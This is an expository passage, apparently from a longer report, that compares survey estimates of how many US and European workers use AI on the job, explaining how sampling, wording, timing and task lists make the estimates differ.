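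The ECB economists also asked how much time AI saved. The median user reported three hours a week, or 7.7 percent of median working time, and 48.8 percent of all workers both used AI and saved time with it. Multiplying the two percentages gives the economists' estimate that AI saved about 3.8 percent of working hours across the economy. However, a total should use the mean, which is higher than the median because a few users reported very large savings, so the workers' answers imply more than 3.8 percent. Those answers may be too high, since Bick and colleagues got only 1.0 to 1.8 percent from workers in European countries earlier in the year.

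### What a comparison between countries requires

Weekly AI use appears to be more common among workers in the euro area than in the United States, judging from two of these surveys. In the Census Bureau's March 2026 survey, roughly 38 percent of American workers had used AI at work in the last week, while 44 percent of workers in the ECB's survey used it at least weekly.

Bick and colleagues found the opposite when they asked workers in the United States and six European countries the same question. In January and February 2026, 43 percent of the American workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32 percent of the Europeans. The European rates ranged from 25.6 percent in Italy to 36.3 percent in the United Kingdom, with France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden in between. Surveys of firms also show more AI use in the United States.

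| Source | Workers covered | How researchers reached them | Use that counts | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Working Conditions Survey | 35 European countries | Random sample, in person | Generative AI for the job | Mostly early 2024 | 12% |
| OECD data on ICT use | Employed people in OECD countries with data | Various national surveys | Generative AI for any purpose | 2025 | 41.1% |
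| Bick and colleagues | Six European countries | Opt-in panel, online | Generative AI for the job | Jan–Feb 2026 | 32% |
| Bick and colleagues | United States | Opt-in panel, online | Generative AI for the job | Jan–Feb 2026 | 43% |
| ECB consumer survey | 11 euro area countries | Online | Any AI at work | 2026 | 52% |
| ECB consumer survey | 11 euro area countries | Online | Any AI at work, at least weekly | August 2026 | 44% |

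Researchers who ask the same question in seven countries have to translate it, and small wording choices can change its meaning. In English, "at work" can mean in the workplace or as part of the job. A French translator must choose between *au travail* and *pour votre travail*, and only the first would clearly include someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at her desk. Bick and colleagues asked about using generative AI "for your job" and gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, which helps because product names are the same in every language. They copied questions from each country's official labor force survey to decide who counted as employed.

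A country's results can depend on who runs the survey. Bick and colleagues compared their rates with those from Eurostat's household survey, which national statistical agencies carry out. The rates differed by only 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points in France, Sweden and the Netherlands, but by 9.9 points in Germany and 12.5 in Italy. The two surveys use different questions, but that alone should shift the results by similar amounts everywhere. Something specific to Germany and Italy, perhaps the translation or the way the agencies collected the answers, probably explains the rest of the gap.

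In Italy the Eurostat figure looks too low. In April 2024, the Italian Survey of Consumer Expectations found that 20.1 percent of people had used AI in the last month and 36.7 percent in the last year, for any purpose. About a year later, Eurostat's survey found that 19.9 percent had used generative AI in the last three months. Because AI use was growing and Eurostat's survey covered three months, its figure should have been clearly higher than the earlier one-month figure. Eurostat's survey therefore probably overstates how far behind Italy was.

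Cross-national comparisons also require recruiting respondents in a similar way in each country. Bick and colleagues used the same commercial panel company, Bilendi, in every country. Bilendi recruits its members online and charged between $1.74 and $3.89 per completed questionnaire. The researchers set quotas and weighted the answers, as in the Real-Time Population Survey. Using one company makes the comparison fairer only if panel members differ from other workers by about the same amount in each country. If Italian panel members are unusually keen on technology and American ones are ordinary, the true gap between the two countries is larger than the measured one. The mix of industries in the European samples resembled that in government surveys, which is reassuring because the researchers hadn't used industry to select people.

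Survey dates affect comparisons between countries because AI use is rising. The ECB's figure rose by 26 points in about two years, or roughly a point a month. At that pace, two countries with identical AI use would appear about six points apart if one were surveyed six months after the other. Bick and colleagues avoided this problem by surveying all seven countries between January 19 and February 2.

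They had also run a round in May and June 2025. Between the two rounds, the share of workers using generative AI rose by 3.6 points in the United States but by only 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy. With about 5,000 respondents per country in the first round and 3,000 in the second, changes that small could easily be chance. However, the ECB's rate for the euro area, where these are the three largest economies, rose by 11 points between its 2025 and 2026 surveys. Adoption may have sped up after February 2026, the wider ECB question may have covered a kind of use that grew faster, or one of the surveys may be wrong about the trend.

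### Industry mix and the gap between the US and Europe

A country can have a high adoption rate simply because more of its people work in offices. To separate this from other causes, Bick and colleagues used an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. They calculated what adoption would be in a European country if each kind of worker there used AI as much as the same kind of worker in the United States.

As a made-up example, suppose 60 percent of workers in the United States have office jobs, and 60 percent of those office workers use AI, compared with 15 percent of everyone else. The national rate is 42 percent. In a second country, 45 percent of workers have office jobs, 50 percent of office workers use AI and 12 percent of the others do. Its rate is about 29 percent, so the gap is 13 points. If the second country had the American rates for each kind of job but kept its own mix of jobs, its rate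 would be about 35 percent. The mix of jobs therefore explains about 7 points of the gap, and lower AI use within the same kind of job explains the other 6.

Bick and colleagues adjusted for education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size together, for employees only. The adoption gap between the United States and the European countries averaged 10.9 percentage points, and differences in the workforce accounted for 6.1 points. About two-thirds of those 6.1 points came from occupation, industry and firm size, and the rest from demographics. The result varied a great deal by country. With the American mix of workers, Sweden would have had nearly the same adoption rate as the United States, while the British rate would have been even lower than it was.

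A raw ranking of countries by AI use therefore partly reflects the mix of jobs in their economies. The raw rate is still the right figure for estimating how much AI could affect national output, because a country with fewer office jobs does have fewer people using AI. But finding out whether German accountants lag behind American ones requires holding the mix of jobs constant.

Bick and colleagues also asked workers whether their employer encouraged them to use AI, and adding the answers to the calculation accounted for nearly all of the remaining gap. I'm wary of reading this as proof that encouragement causes use.

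An employer may encourage AI use because many of its workers already use it, and workers who use AI are more likely to remember being encouraged. In Henseke's data, workers' education, the kind of tasks they do and their say in workplace decisions also help to explain who takes up AI.

The gap is wider still in time spent using AI. Bick and colleagues estimate that workers in the United States spent 5.2 percent of all working hours using generative AI, about double the share in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy. The estimate is rough because respondents chose from ranges of time. For example, the economists counted "less than 15 minutes" a day as 7.5 minutes and "more than 4 hours" as four hours, which understates use by the heaviest users.

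### How few workers remain in each occupation

International survey samples sound large because they combine many countries. The OECD surveyed 22,000 workers in 2026, an average of about 1,700 per country. The table divides the average national sample by the number of groups at three levels of ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations (10 major groups, 43 sub-major groups and 436 unit groups).

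| Survey | Workers per country | Per major group | Per sub-major group | Per unit group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2022 | 710 | 71 | 17 | 2 |
| European Working Conditions Survey, 2024 | 1,050 | 105 | 24 | 2 |
| OECD, 2026 | 1,700 | 170 | 39 | 4 |
| Bick and colleagues, 2026 | 3,000 | 300 | 69 | 7 |

Occupations vary in size, so some groups would have more workers than this and many would have none. If accountants make up 1 percent of a country's workforce, the OECD's 2026 sample would contain about 17 of them. If five use AI, the rate is 29 percent, and if six do, it is 35 percent. One person could therefore account for a six-point difference between German and Austrian accountants.

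Researchers can combine countries to get a larger sample. Across all 13 countries, the OECD would have about 220 accountants, enough for a rough rate but not for comparing countries. Combining makes most sense when the pattern is similar everywhere, as Bick and colleagues found for broad occupations. In all seven countries in their study, fewer than 27 percent of personal service workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with more than half of workers in computer and mathematical occupations.

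Henseke found another way to use small samples. He gave each occupation an exposure score and estimated how steeply adoption rises with the score. He estimated this slope from all respondents together, so he didn't need a reliable rate for each occupation. The slope was steeper for workers with higher education and for those whose jobs involve more analysis, reading and writing. It was also steeper in countries where more people regularly use computers at work. The gap between men and women was concentrated in the most exposed occupations.

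This method treats two occupations with the same score as alike, so if accountants and paralegals had equal scores but accountants used AI twice as much, the slope wouldn't show the difference. Henseke also looked for signs that AI had begun to change which tasks people do and found no clear effect. Only about one worker in eight was using generative AI at the time, so a real effect could have been too small to detect.

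## Asking workers about their own tasks: the Real-Time Population Survey

In the Real-Time Population Survey, Bick and colleagues show each worker activities from their own occupation, which avoids the vagueness of using one task list for everyone, as the Census Bureau does. The survey takes about ten minutes online and now reaches about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64 every quarter.

The economists added questions about generative AI in August 2024, and at first they, too, gave workers in every occupation the same list of tasks. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, at least a quarter of the workers who used AI ticked each of the ten tasks on it, such as developing new ideas. These tasks were too general to show how an accountant's use differs from a teacher's. In August 2025 the economists introduced the occupation-specific lists, which they used again in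 November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026.

### From a job title to ten activities

Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, supplies the respondents. It charges $5.50 for each completed questionnaire and passes on $1.65 to $2.75 to the respondent. Paying people per questionnaire tempts some to click through without reading, so the economists drop anyone who finishes in under half the typical time or won't promise to give their best answers. Qualtrics staff remove replies that look suspicious, and the economists check the free-text answers for signs of bots.

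Suppose that Marta, the auditor whose firm forbids pasting client records into outside software, belongs to the panel and accepts an invitation. She answers questions about her work and pay, many of which the economists copied word for word from the Current Population Survey (CPS). She then starts typing her job title into a search box and picks the one that fits from suggestions drawn from a list of over 40,000.

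About 40 percent of workers pick a suggestion. For the rest, a program from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health uses their job title and industry to propose the five most likely occupations. The economists exclude the workers who reject all five, about 4 percent of all employed respondents. Letting workers confirm their own occupation should prevent some coding mistakes.

Marta's title leads to 13-2011, the code for accountants and auditors. The economists need the ten most important activities for that code, but O*NET has importance scores only for its task statements, not for the shorter detailed work activities they are grouped under. Workers in each occupation rate every statement from 1 to 5, and O*NET converts the averages to a scale from 0 to 100. The economists score each activity by averaging the scores of its task statements. If two statements under "Prepare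 financial documents" scored 80 and 70, the activity would score 75.

The survey shows workers activities instead of the task statements themselves, because many of the statements are long and technical. One statement begins "Typeset and measure dimensions, spacing, and positioning of page elements" and continues for another 16 words. The matching activity is to proofread documents for accuracy.

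Marta sees her ten activities and ticks the ones she does herself. Say she ticks six, including preparing financial documents, examining accounts and reporting her findings to managers. (The average worker ticks 4.7, and about 1 percent tick none.) She then reads a definition of generative AI and says she uses it for her job. Next, she sees her six activities again, with the question "For which of these activities do you regularly use Generative AI?" She ticks only reporting findings, because she uses a chatbot to tidy the wording of her audit reports.

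The word "regularly" appears in the task question but not in the earlier question about Marta's job. If she had used a chatbot only once, she could truthfully say that she uses AI for her job and then tick no tasks.

The economists weight the sample to match the CPS, raking it to 48 sets of totals with 295 categories in all. These totals cover the usual demographic traits, employment status and broad occupation. Weighting by occupation keeps an excess of office workers in the sample from raising the estimated national rate of AI use.

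### The task adoption rate

A task's adoption rate is the share of workers performing it who regularly use AI for it. Marta performs six tasks and regularly uses AI for one, so she counts in six denominators and one numerator. Workers who say they don't use AI for their jobs aren't asked the second task question, but they still count in the denominators as non-users.

Bick and colleagues want these rates partly to estimate how much AI raises output. In their simple model, the gain for the whole economy is

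gain = sum over all tasks of (ω × a × g)

Here ω is a task's share of all work, a is its adoption rate, and g is how much more productive AI makes the workers who use it for that task. Suppose writing reports is 3 percent of all work, 60 percent of the people who do it use AI, and AI makes them 20 percent more productive. Using AI to write reports would then raise output by 0.03 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.0036, or 0.36 percent.

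The survey provides the adoption rate, a, and an approximation of ω. It doesn't measure g for each task, so the economists suggest estimating it from workers' reports of time saved or from experiments. A capability test can't replace the adoption rate in this calculation, because a task that AI does well adds nothing if nobody uses AI for it.

### How far use had spread by May 2026

Bick and colleagues report that 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 33 percent in August 2024. The rate rose in each of the last six quarters. The average user's weekly hours with AI at work stayed flat, so total use grew mainly because more people started using it.

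The economists combined the four waves that included task questions, which gave them nearly 14,000 workers, to get enough respondents in each occupation and task. The combined rates are averages over nine months in which overall adoption rose by about eight percentage points, so many of these rates were probably out of date by May 2026.

| Adoption rate | Share of detailed occupations | Share of tasks |
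|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 19% | 57% |
| 20–50% | 41% | 40% |
| 50–70% | 24% | 3% |
| Over 70% | 16% | None |

Bick and colleagues describe AI adoption as "widespread but shallow". Adoption exceeds 20 percent in over 80 percent of occupations and for over 40 percent of tasks, but it exceeds 50 percent for fewer than 3 percent of tasks and does not exceed 70 percent for any.

In these percentages, the economists weight each occupation by its number of workers. "Over 80 percent of occupations" therefore means that the occupations with adoption above 20 percent contain over 80 percent of the workers, not that they make up over 80 percent of job titles. The economists also weight tasks by how many workers perform them, and leave out any occupation or task with fewer than 20 respondents.

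AI use is highest in computing and professional jobs. Among computer and information research scientists, 87 percent use AI, as do 80 percent of public relations specialists and personal financial advisors. Use is lowest among animal caretakers (5 percent) and receptionists and information clerks (8 percent). By task, use is highest for reading documents to gather technical information and for preparing research reports, both at 61 percent. No one reported regularly using AI to drive trucks or to collect biological specimens from patients.

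An occupation can have a much higher adoption rate than any of its tasks because a worker who uses AI for only one task still counts as a user. Suppose an office has ten accountants who all perform the same ten tasks, and each uses AI for a different one. The adoption rate for accountants is 100 percent, but the rate for every task is 10 percent. Part of the difference may come from the survey's wording, since occasional users can count toward the occupation's rate without ticking any task. Others may use AI mainly for work that isn't among their ten listed tasks.

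### Exposure scores and actual use

Researchers often use exposure scores to estimate which jobs AI will affect. Bick and colleagues compared their adoption rates with several of these scores, including three versions (α, β and ζ) by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who judged whether AI could at least double a worker's productivity at a task. Each successive version assumes more capable AI. Felten and colleagues (2021) matched the abilities each occupation needs with those AI has demonstrated, and Webb (2020) compared job tasks with the text of patents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) scored occupations by their exposure to machine learning four years before ChatGPT was released.

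The table shows each score's R², the share of the variation in adoption rates that it explains. An R² of 100 percent means the rates and scores fall exactly on a straight line, and zero means they have no linear relationship.

| Exposure score | Variation explained across occupations | Variation explained across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 0.6% | No task scores |
| Eloundou and colleagues, α | 4.5% | 6.5% |
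| Webb | 22.8% | No task scores |
| Eloundou and colleagues, β | 40.2% | 33.8% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | 49.6% | 43.9% |
| Felten and colleagues | 52.9% | No task scores |

The best scores explain about half of the differences in AI use between occupations, but they leave large errors for particular jobs. A line fitted between the ζ scores and the survey's own adoption rates gives an expected rate of 61 percent for medical secretaries and administrative assistants, but only 17 percent use AI. For receptionists, the expected rate is 54 percent and the actual rate is 8 percent. Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast these expected rates.

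In the economists' model, a worker uses AI for a task only if the productivity gain exceeds the cost of adopting it. That cost depends on the task, the worker and the combination of the two. Medical secretaries, for example, handle confidential records, which raises the cost for everyone in that job. Some workers may also have weaker computer skills or less to gain from working faster. The survey can't show which of these barriers matters most.

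Adoption was higher than expected among special education teachers (71 percent, against 39), construction equipment operators (61 percent, against 20) and laundry and dry-cleaning workers (49 percent, against 21). The economists suggest that these workers have a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs. That makes sense for teachers who plan their own lessons but seems strained for laundry workers. Some occupations had as few as 20 respondents, so a few careless answers or wrong job codes could also produce such results.

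### Why workers in the same occupation differ

Predicting whether a particular worker uses AI is much harder than ranking occupations. A worker's detailed occupation explains 17.6 percent of the variation in AI use between workers, and the best exposure scores explain less than 9 percent.

These figures make occupation seem less important than it is. Since each worker either uses AI or doesn't, even large differences between groups explain little of the variation in use. Suppose half of all workers are in occupations where 30 percent use AI and half are in occupations where 60 percent do. The second group is twice as likely to use AI, but the difference between the groups explains only 9 percent of the variation. Still, the 17.6 percent figure means that many people with the same job make different choices.

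Some people use AI for much more of their work than others. Bick and colleagues looked at every pairing of a worker with a task that worker performs. The task alone explained 11 percent of the variation in AI use. Adding education, race, sex and age raised this to 13 percent, while accounting for each person's general tendency to use AI raised it to 44 percent. Some of that tendency may reflect differences in how people answer questionnaires, since one AI user may tick every activity for which she has ever tried a chatbot while another with the same habits ticks only her main use.

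The economists think that learning is part of the explanation. Once Marta has worked out how to get a usable audit report from a chatbot, she has less to learn before trying it on a memo. Consistent with this, people who had been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, after the economists adjusted for occupation, number of tasks and some demographic traits. But people who try AI early may also be more inclined to use it for many tasks.

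To separate learning from personality, the economists measured how often other workers use AI for each person's tasks. For example, two workers might both write reports, but one also analyzes data, for which AI is popular, while the other inspects equipment, for which it isn't. If learning carries over, the first should use AI more for her reports. The economists estimated that when the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI rises by 10 percentage points, her chance of using AI for a given task rises by 5.4 to 7 percentage points. Using the same method, they found that people whose tasks led them to use AI at work were more likely to use it at home.

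This is suggestive, but it assumes that keen AI users don't choose jobs with AI-friendly tasks. When the economists compared only workers in the same detailed occupation, the estimate fell from between 5.4 and 7 points to 1.3, which they consider too uncertain to rely on. These workers' tasks are so similar that they offer little basis for comparison. The case for learning therefore relies on comparing people in different occupations, such as accountants and human resources specialists, who may have had different attitudes to software from the start.

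### Where the design could go wrong

The survey's most obvious weakness is its opt-in panel, because people who answer online surveys for money may be unusually comfortable with chatbots. Bick and colleagues' weighted sample matches the CPS almost perfectly on broad occupation because they used broad occupation to make the weights. Traits they didn't weight for are a better test. The correlation between industry shares in the two surveys is 0.94 after weighting. For college majors, which they compared with another Census Bureau survey, it is 0.85. Before weighting, the most overrepresented major was computing, mathematics and statistics, whose graduates probably use AI more than most.

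In the most relevant check, the survey's rate of ChatGPT use closely matched the rate in a 2024 Pew survey that recruited people from randomly chosen addresses and included some without internet access. This is good evidence that the panel wasn't badly skewed in 2024, at least for overall use of ChatGPT, but weaker evidence about work tasks in 2026.

Showing only ten activities also leaves out part of every job. To see how much this matters, the economists used O*NET's full lists and the CPS's occupation counts to calculate how common each task should be. The correlation with how often each task appeared in their survey was about 0.87, so the ten-activity limit doesn't badly distort which tasks are common.

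This doesn't show that people use AI equally often for the missing tasks. The economists chose activities by importance to the job, and AI may be most useful for the less important ones. An auditor's main duty is to examine accounts, but she might use a chatbot mostly for emails and meeting notes. If those aren't among her ten activities, she has nowhere to report them. The comparison also assumes that O*NET's job descriptions are correct, so it can't reveal tasks missing from them.

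Task adoption rates also ignore time. Marta counts equally in the rate for a task that fills 20 hours of her week and in the rate for one that takes ten minutes. The economists' estimate of each task's share of work, the ω in their formula, has the same problem because it counts how many people do a task, not how long they spend on it.

The survey asks how much time workers spend using AI across their whole job. In *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) estimate that workers use AI for between 2.0 and 8.1 percent of all working hours. The range is wide because workers choose from broad bands of time.

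Ranking occupations by adoption alone would miss how heavily some office and administrative workers use AI. Only 27 percent of workers in these jobs used it, but those who did spent 17.8 percent of their working hours on it, the highest share of any group. Among architects, engineers and scientists, 41 percent used AI, but those users spent only 9.3 percent of their hours on it.

Workers also can't report AI use that they don't notice, such as accepting a suggested ending to a sentence in an email program. Bick and colleagues therefore call their estimates a lower bound. That may be wrong if the panel is keener on AI than workers in general, which would push the estimates up. It's unclear which error is larger.

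### The same ten tasks for everyone

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends, and the polling company Ipsos made nearly the opposite choices in their July 2026 task survey. They used a probability panel and showed all workers the same ten tasks. Ipsos (2026) screened 1,747 adults, found 1,106 with jobs, and kept 1,103 after quality checks. Unlike Bick and colleagues, it didn't weight the sample by occupation.

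Epoch AI chose ten tasks from O*NET that are common in knowledge work, such as maintaining records, analyzing data and advising others on business matters. Workers ticked the tasks that were "a regular part" of their job. For each one, they then said whether they did it without AI, used AI for some of it, let AI do most or all of it, had tried AI and stopped, or hadn't tried it.

Among workers who do each task, the share using AI ranged from 25 percent for maintaining records to 57 percent for designing computer systems and software, according to Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). Only 10 percent of workers said AI did most or all of the task of designing systems and software, and the figure was below 7 percent for every other task.

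The two surveys can be compared on one task, designing computer or information systems. Bick and colleagues found that 52 percent of workers who do this task use AI for it. That is close to Epoch AI's 57 percent, especially since Bick and colleagues did most of their interviews months earlier, when fewer people used AI. The agreement is some reassurance about the opt-in panel. But the two groups of workers differ slightly, because Bick and colleagues offered the task only to people in occupations where it ranks among the top ten tasks. In Epoch AI's survey, an accountant who builds her own spreadsheets could tick it too.

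The article's headline comes from a different question. One in five workers said that AI now mostly or entirely handles at least one task that they or their team used to hand off to a coworker or contractor. The figure does not estimate how many people's work AI has replaced, because the question covers the whole team and five colleagues could all report the same lost contract.

Like the Census Bureau's list, this one can miss uses specific to an occupation. To find such uses, Ipsos (2026) randomly chose about a tenth of the people who used AI for work and asked them to describe their tasks in their own words. It also asked AI users whether they had seen AI summaries in search results or used AI features inside other products, which should remind some of uses they would otherwise forget.

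Unlike Bick and colleagues, Ipsos also asked workers how many hours they spent on individual tasks. But workers answered only for tasks they already did with AI, and for no more than five of them. Researchers still can't calculate each task's share of total working time, because they don't have hours for tasks done without AI.

Epoch AI began a monthly survey in October 2026, with 2,015 adults in the first round. Its *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that changes in wording since July may affect comparisons. The new survey's list of AI services includes a made-up one, and Ipsos removes anyone who claims to have used it.

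The July sample is too small to study particular occupations. Workers chose their occupation from detailed lists, which included an entry for accountants, auditors and financial examiners, but only 469 of the 1,103 had used AI at least partly for work. Epoch AI combined the detailed jobs into broad groups when it published results by occupation, and one group covers trades, production and transport.

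## Why surveys report different adoption rates

There are at least five recent estimates of the share of US workers who use AI. The Census Bureau's estimate is 55 percent and the Real-Time Population Survey's is 45 percent, while those from Gallup, the Pew Research Center and the Federal Reserve range from 25 to 53 percent. Much of the disagreement disappears when the rates cover the same period, but the Federal Reserve's rate remains far below the rest.

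### Recent rates for US workers

Gallup has the largest sample, with 23,717 employees answering in February 2026 (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, 2026). They picked one of seven frequencies, from daily to never (The Common Sense, *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work*, 2026). Half used AI in their role at least a few times a year, 28 percent at least a few times a week and 13 percent daily. In August, those shares were 53, 32 and 16 percent (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Gallup doesn't count people who use AI once a year or less as users, and it samples people who work for organizations, which seems to leave out the self-employed.

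Pew first asks adults whether they ever use a chatbot, then asks those who do what they use it for. In February 2026, 60 percent of workers used chatbots, and 63 percent of those used them "for tasks at work". Multiplying the two gives the 38 percent of employed adults reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

The Federal Reserve asks in its yearly survey of household finances, "Did you use Generative AI at your job last month?" (*Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025*, 2026). It tells respondents not to count AI results from search engines. One in four workers said yes (*Employment and Job Quality*).

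| Survey | Date | Sample | How researchers reached people | Use that counts | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | March 2026 | About 13,564 replies expected, including people without jobs | Random addresses | AI for any of 11 job tasks | Longer than a week | 55% |
| Gallup | February 2026 | 23,717 employees | Probability panel | AI in one's role | At least a few times a year | 50% (53% in August) |
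| Bick and colleagues | May 2026 | About 5,000 adults aged 18–64, including people without jobs | Opt-in panel | Generative AI for the job | None stated | 45% |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | February 2026 | 3,038 workers | Probability panel | Chatbots for tasks at work | "Ever" | 38% |
| Federal Reserve | October 2025 | 7,488 workers | Probability panel | Generative AI at the job, without AI search results | Last month | 25% |

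The rates differ partly because adoption grew between surveys. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that Gallup's broadest rate was 45 percent in August 2025, so it rose eight points in a year. The Federal Reserve would probably have found a rate a few points higher if it had run its survey in the spring of 2026.

### Converting the rates to the same period

The Census Bureau's figure of 55 percent of workers falls to about 38 percent if it includes only those who used AI in the last week (70 percent of the 55 percent), and to about 13 percent if it includes only daily users (24 percent of the 55 percent).

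The 13 percent matches Gallup's daily rate from a month earlier. The 38 percent is close to the Real-Time Population Survey's rate for the same period. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week. The gap between the headline rates has shrunk from ten points to about one.

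Gallup's 28 percent is consistent with these higher figures because it counts only workers who use AI a few times a week or more. A worker who used AI once last week counts toward the Census Bureau's 38 percent but has no reason to tell Gallup that she uses it a few times a week.

The surveys also agree on daily use in late 2025. Gallup's autumn poll of more than 22,000 workers found that 12 percent used AI daily (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board note (Allen, 2026), reports the same share for November from the Real-Time Population Survey. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) put that survey's question word for word to another commercial panel. It found an adoption rate in the mid-to-high 30s for the end of 2025, and about a third of those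 users, or roughly 12 percent of workers, used AI every weekday.

The Federal Reserve's survey doesn't fit. Thirty percent of its AI users used AI at least daily, and 71 percent used it at least weekly. Multiplying these shares by 25 percent gives the last row of the table.

| Survey | Any use | Last week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, March 2026 | 55% | 38% | 13% |
| Kemp (Gallup), February 2026 | 50% | 28% (a few times a week or more) | 13% |
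| Allen (Real-Time Population Survey), November 2025 | 41% | 35% | 12% |
| Federal Reserve, October 2025 | 25% | 18% | 7–8% |

At each frequency, the Federal Reserve's rate is about half to two-thirds of the Real-Time Population Survey's, even though Federal Reserve staff based their question on that survey's and used the same definition of generative AI. The reference period can explain only part of the gap. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 35 percent had used AI in the last week and 41 percent said they used it at all, so the share for the last month should lie between those figures. Asking about the last month therefore explains at most 6 of the 16 points, and at least 10 must have other causes.

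Age doesn't explain the rest of the difference. The Federal Reserve includes workers over 64, who use AI less, while the Real-Time Population Survey leaves them out. But the Federal Reserve's rate was just 31 percent among workers aged 30 to 44, the age group that used AI most. The opt-in panel behind the higher rate doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because Gallup recruits its panel at random and its daily rate agrees with the opt-in panel's.

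Two surveys with the same question can also show different trends. Hartley and colleagues found that adoption leveled off in the second half of 2025 and fell slightly at the end of the year. But in the Real-Time Population Survey, adoption growth in the last quarter of 2025 was the fastest so far.

### How much use it takes to count

In September 2025, 21 percent of workers told Pew Research Center that at least some of their work was done with AI. Pew put the question to 5,010 workers, and 65 percent said they didn't use AI much or at all in their job, according to SSRS's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job*. Five months later, Pew used the same panel for a survey that asked about chatbots and "tasks at work", and the adoption rate was 38 percent.

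Growth probably accounts for only a small part of that 17-point difference, because Gallup's broadest rate rose by just five points between August and February. The two questions have different thresholds. An auditor who has a chatbot reword a paragraph twice a month uses it for tasks at work, but she may still feel that she does her own work and honestly answer "not much" to the earlier question.

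Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) uses a third kind of threshold. It reports that half of employed people who had used AI in the past week used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. This figure is not an adoption rate, because its base is recent users rather than all workers, and because it leaves out people who use AI for work but use it more for personal tasks. An accountant who asks a chatbot ten questions about tax law and twenty about her garden would not be counted in that half.

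### "AI" and "generative AI"

Adoption rates can depend heavily on how a survey defines AI. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked executives in its monthly Survey of Business Uncertainty which of seven kinds of AI their firms used, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and text generation with large language models. According to Allen, firms using any of the seven employed 78 percent of the labor force, while firms using large language models employed 54 percent. The same executives answered on the same day, so the 24-point difference is due entirely to the definition.

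The definition of AI seems to have a much smaller effect on adoption rates for workers. The Census Bureau's definition includes machine learning and voice recognition, but its converted rate of 38 percent is no higher than would be expected from the Real-Time Population Survey. In that survey, use of generative AI in the last week rose from 35 percent in November to 39 percent in the spring.

A likely reason is that most people don't think of machine learning when they hear "AI". When Pew asked adults to name the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 percent named chatbots, but only 3 percent named search engines and 2 percent virtual assistants. An executive whose factory has robots will tick "robotics" on a list, but workers there may not think to mention them. The two worker surveys could also agree by chance, if the broader definition raised the Census Bureau's rate and something in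 its sample lowered it.

### A list of tasks or a single question

The Census Bureau counts a worker as a user if she picks any of the 11 tasks, so each task gives her another chance to remember using AI. Bick and colleagues and Hartley and colleagues also show lists of tasks, but only to people who have already said they use generative AI for their jobs. Workers who forgot and answered no don't see the lists, so they aren't counted as users.

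No published test from these surveys has given each format to a random half of the same sample of workers, so the effect of format on the rate is uncertain. Comparing the Census Bureau's list with Gallup's suggests where the effect may lie. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 52 percent of employees used AI in the second quarter of 2026. Of those users, 51 percent used it for writing and editing and 49 percent for search or research.

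| Use of AI at work | Gallup, share of all workers | Census Bureau, share of all workers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 27% | 32% |
| Searching for information | 25% | 37% |

The Census Bureau's figure is higher by 5 percentage points for writing and 12 for searching. If the bureau's list of items only helped people remember, it should have raised both figures by similar amounts. The larger gap for searching suggests that some of the bureau's respondents counted ordinary web searches, which now often include an AI summary. This is weak evidence, because the two organizations worded their items differently.

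### AI inside other software

Pew's February survey shows that some adults encounter AI without using a chatbot. Sixty percent said they read AI summaries above search results and 49 percent said they used chatbots, so at least 11 percent read the summaries without using a chatbot. Another 10 percent weren't sure whether they had read a summary. Thirty-six percent said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, while 16 percent used chatbots that often.

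One sentence in the questionnaire can determine whether these people count as users. The Federal Reserve tells respondents to leave out AI search results, but the Real-Time Population Survey's core question doesn't. The 11 percent is about as large as the gap of 10 points or more that the reference period couldn't explain.

That makes the instruction a plausible explanation for the gap, but Pew's figures cover all adults and all purposes, and people who only read AI summaries may not think of themselves as using generative AI for their jobs. The Federal Reserve could settle the question at little cost by omitting the instruction for a random half of its sample. Until then, its 25 percent figure is best read as the rate of deliberate use.

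### Hiding AI use, or claiming it

Workers may hide their AI use if their employer forbids it, or overstate it if their employer expects it. Allen thinks the direction of this misreporting has probably changed over time. When chatbots were new, companies worried about leaks of confidential data, and early surveys found many employees using AI without approval. More recently, executives have come under pressure to present AI as a source of efficiency.

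In the Federal Reserve's survey, 19 percent of workers agreed that their employer encouraged them to use AI, and 45 percent disagreed. So most workers can't have felt strong pressure to claim they used AI in late 2025. The pressure may be much stronger for the executives who answer surveys of firms.

Survey researchers use list experiments to estimate how many people lie when asked a sensitive question directly. They show a random half of the sample four harmless statements and ask how many are true of them, without asking which. The other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, the sensitive statement is true of about 30 percent of people. If only 20 percent say yes when asked directly, about 10 percent of people are hiding it.

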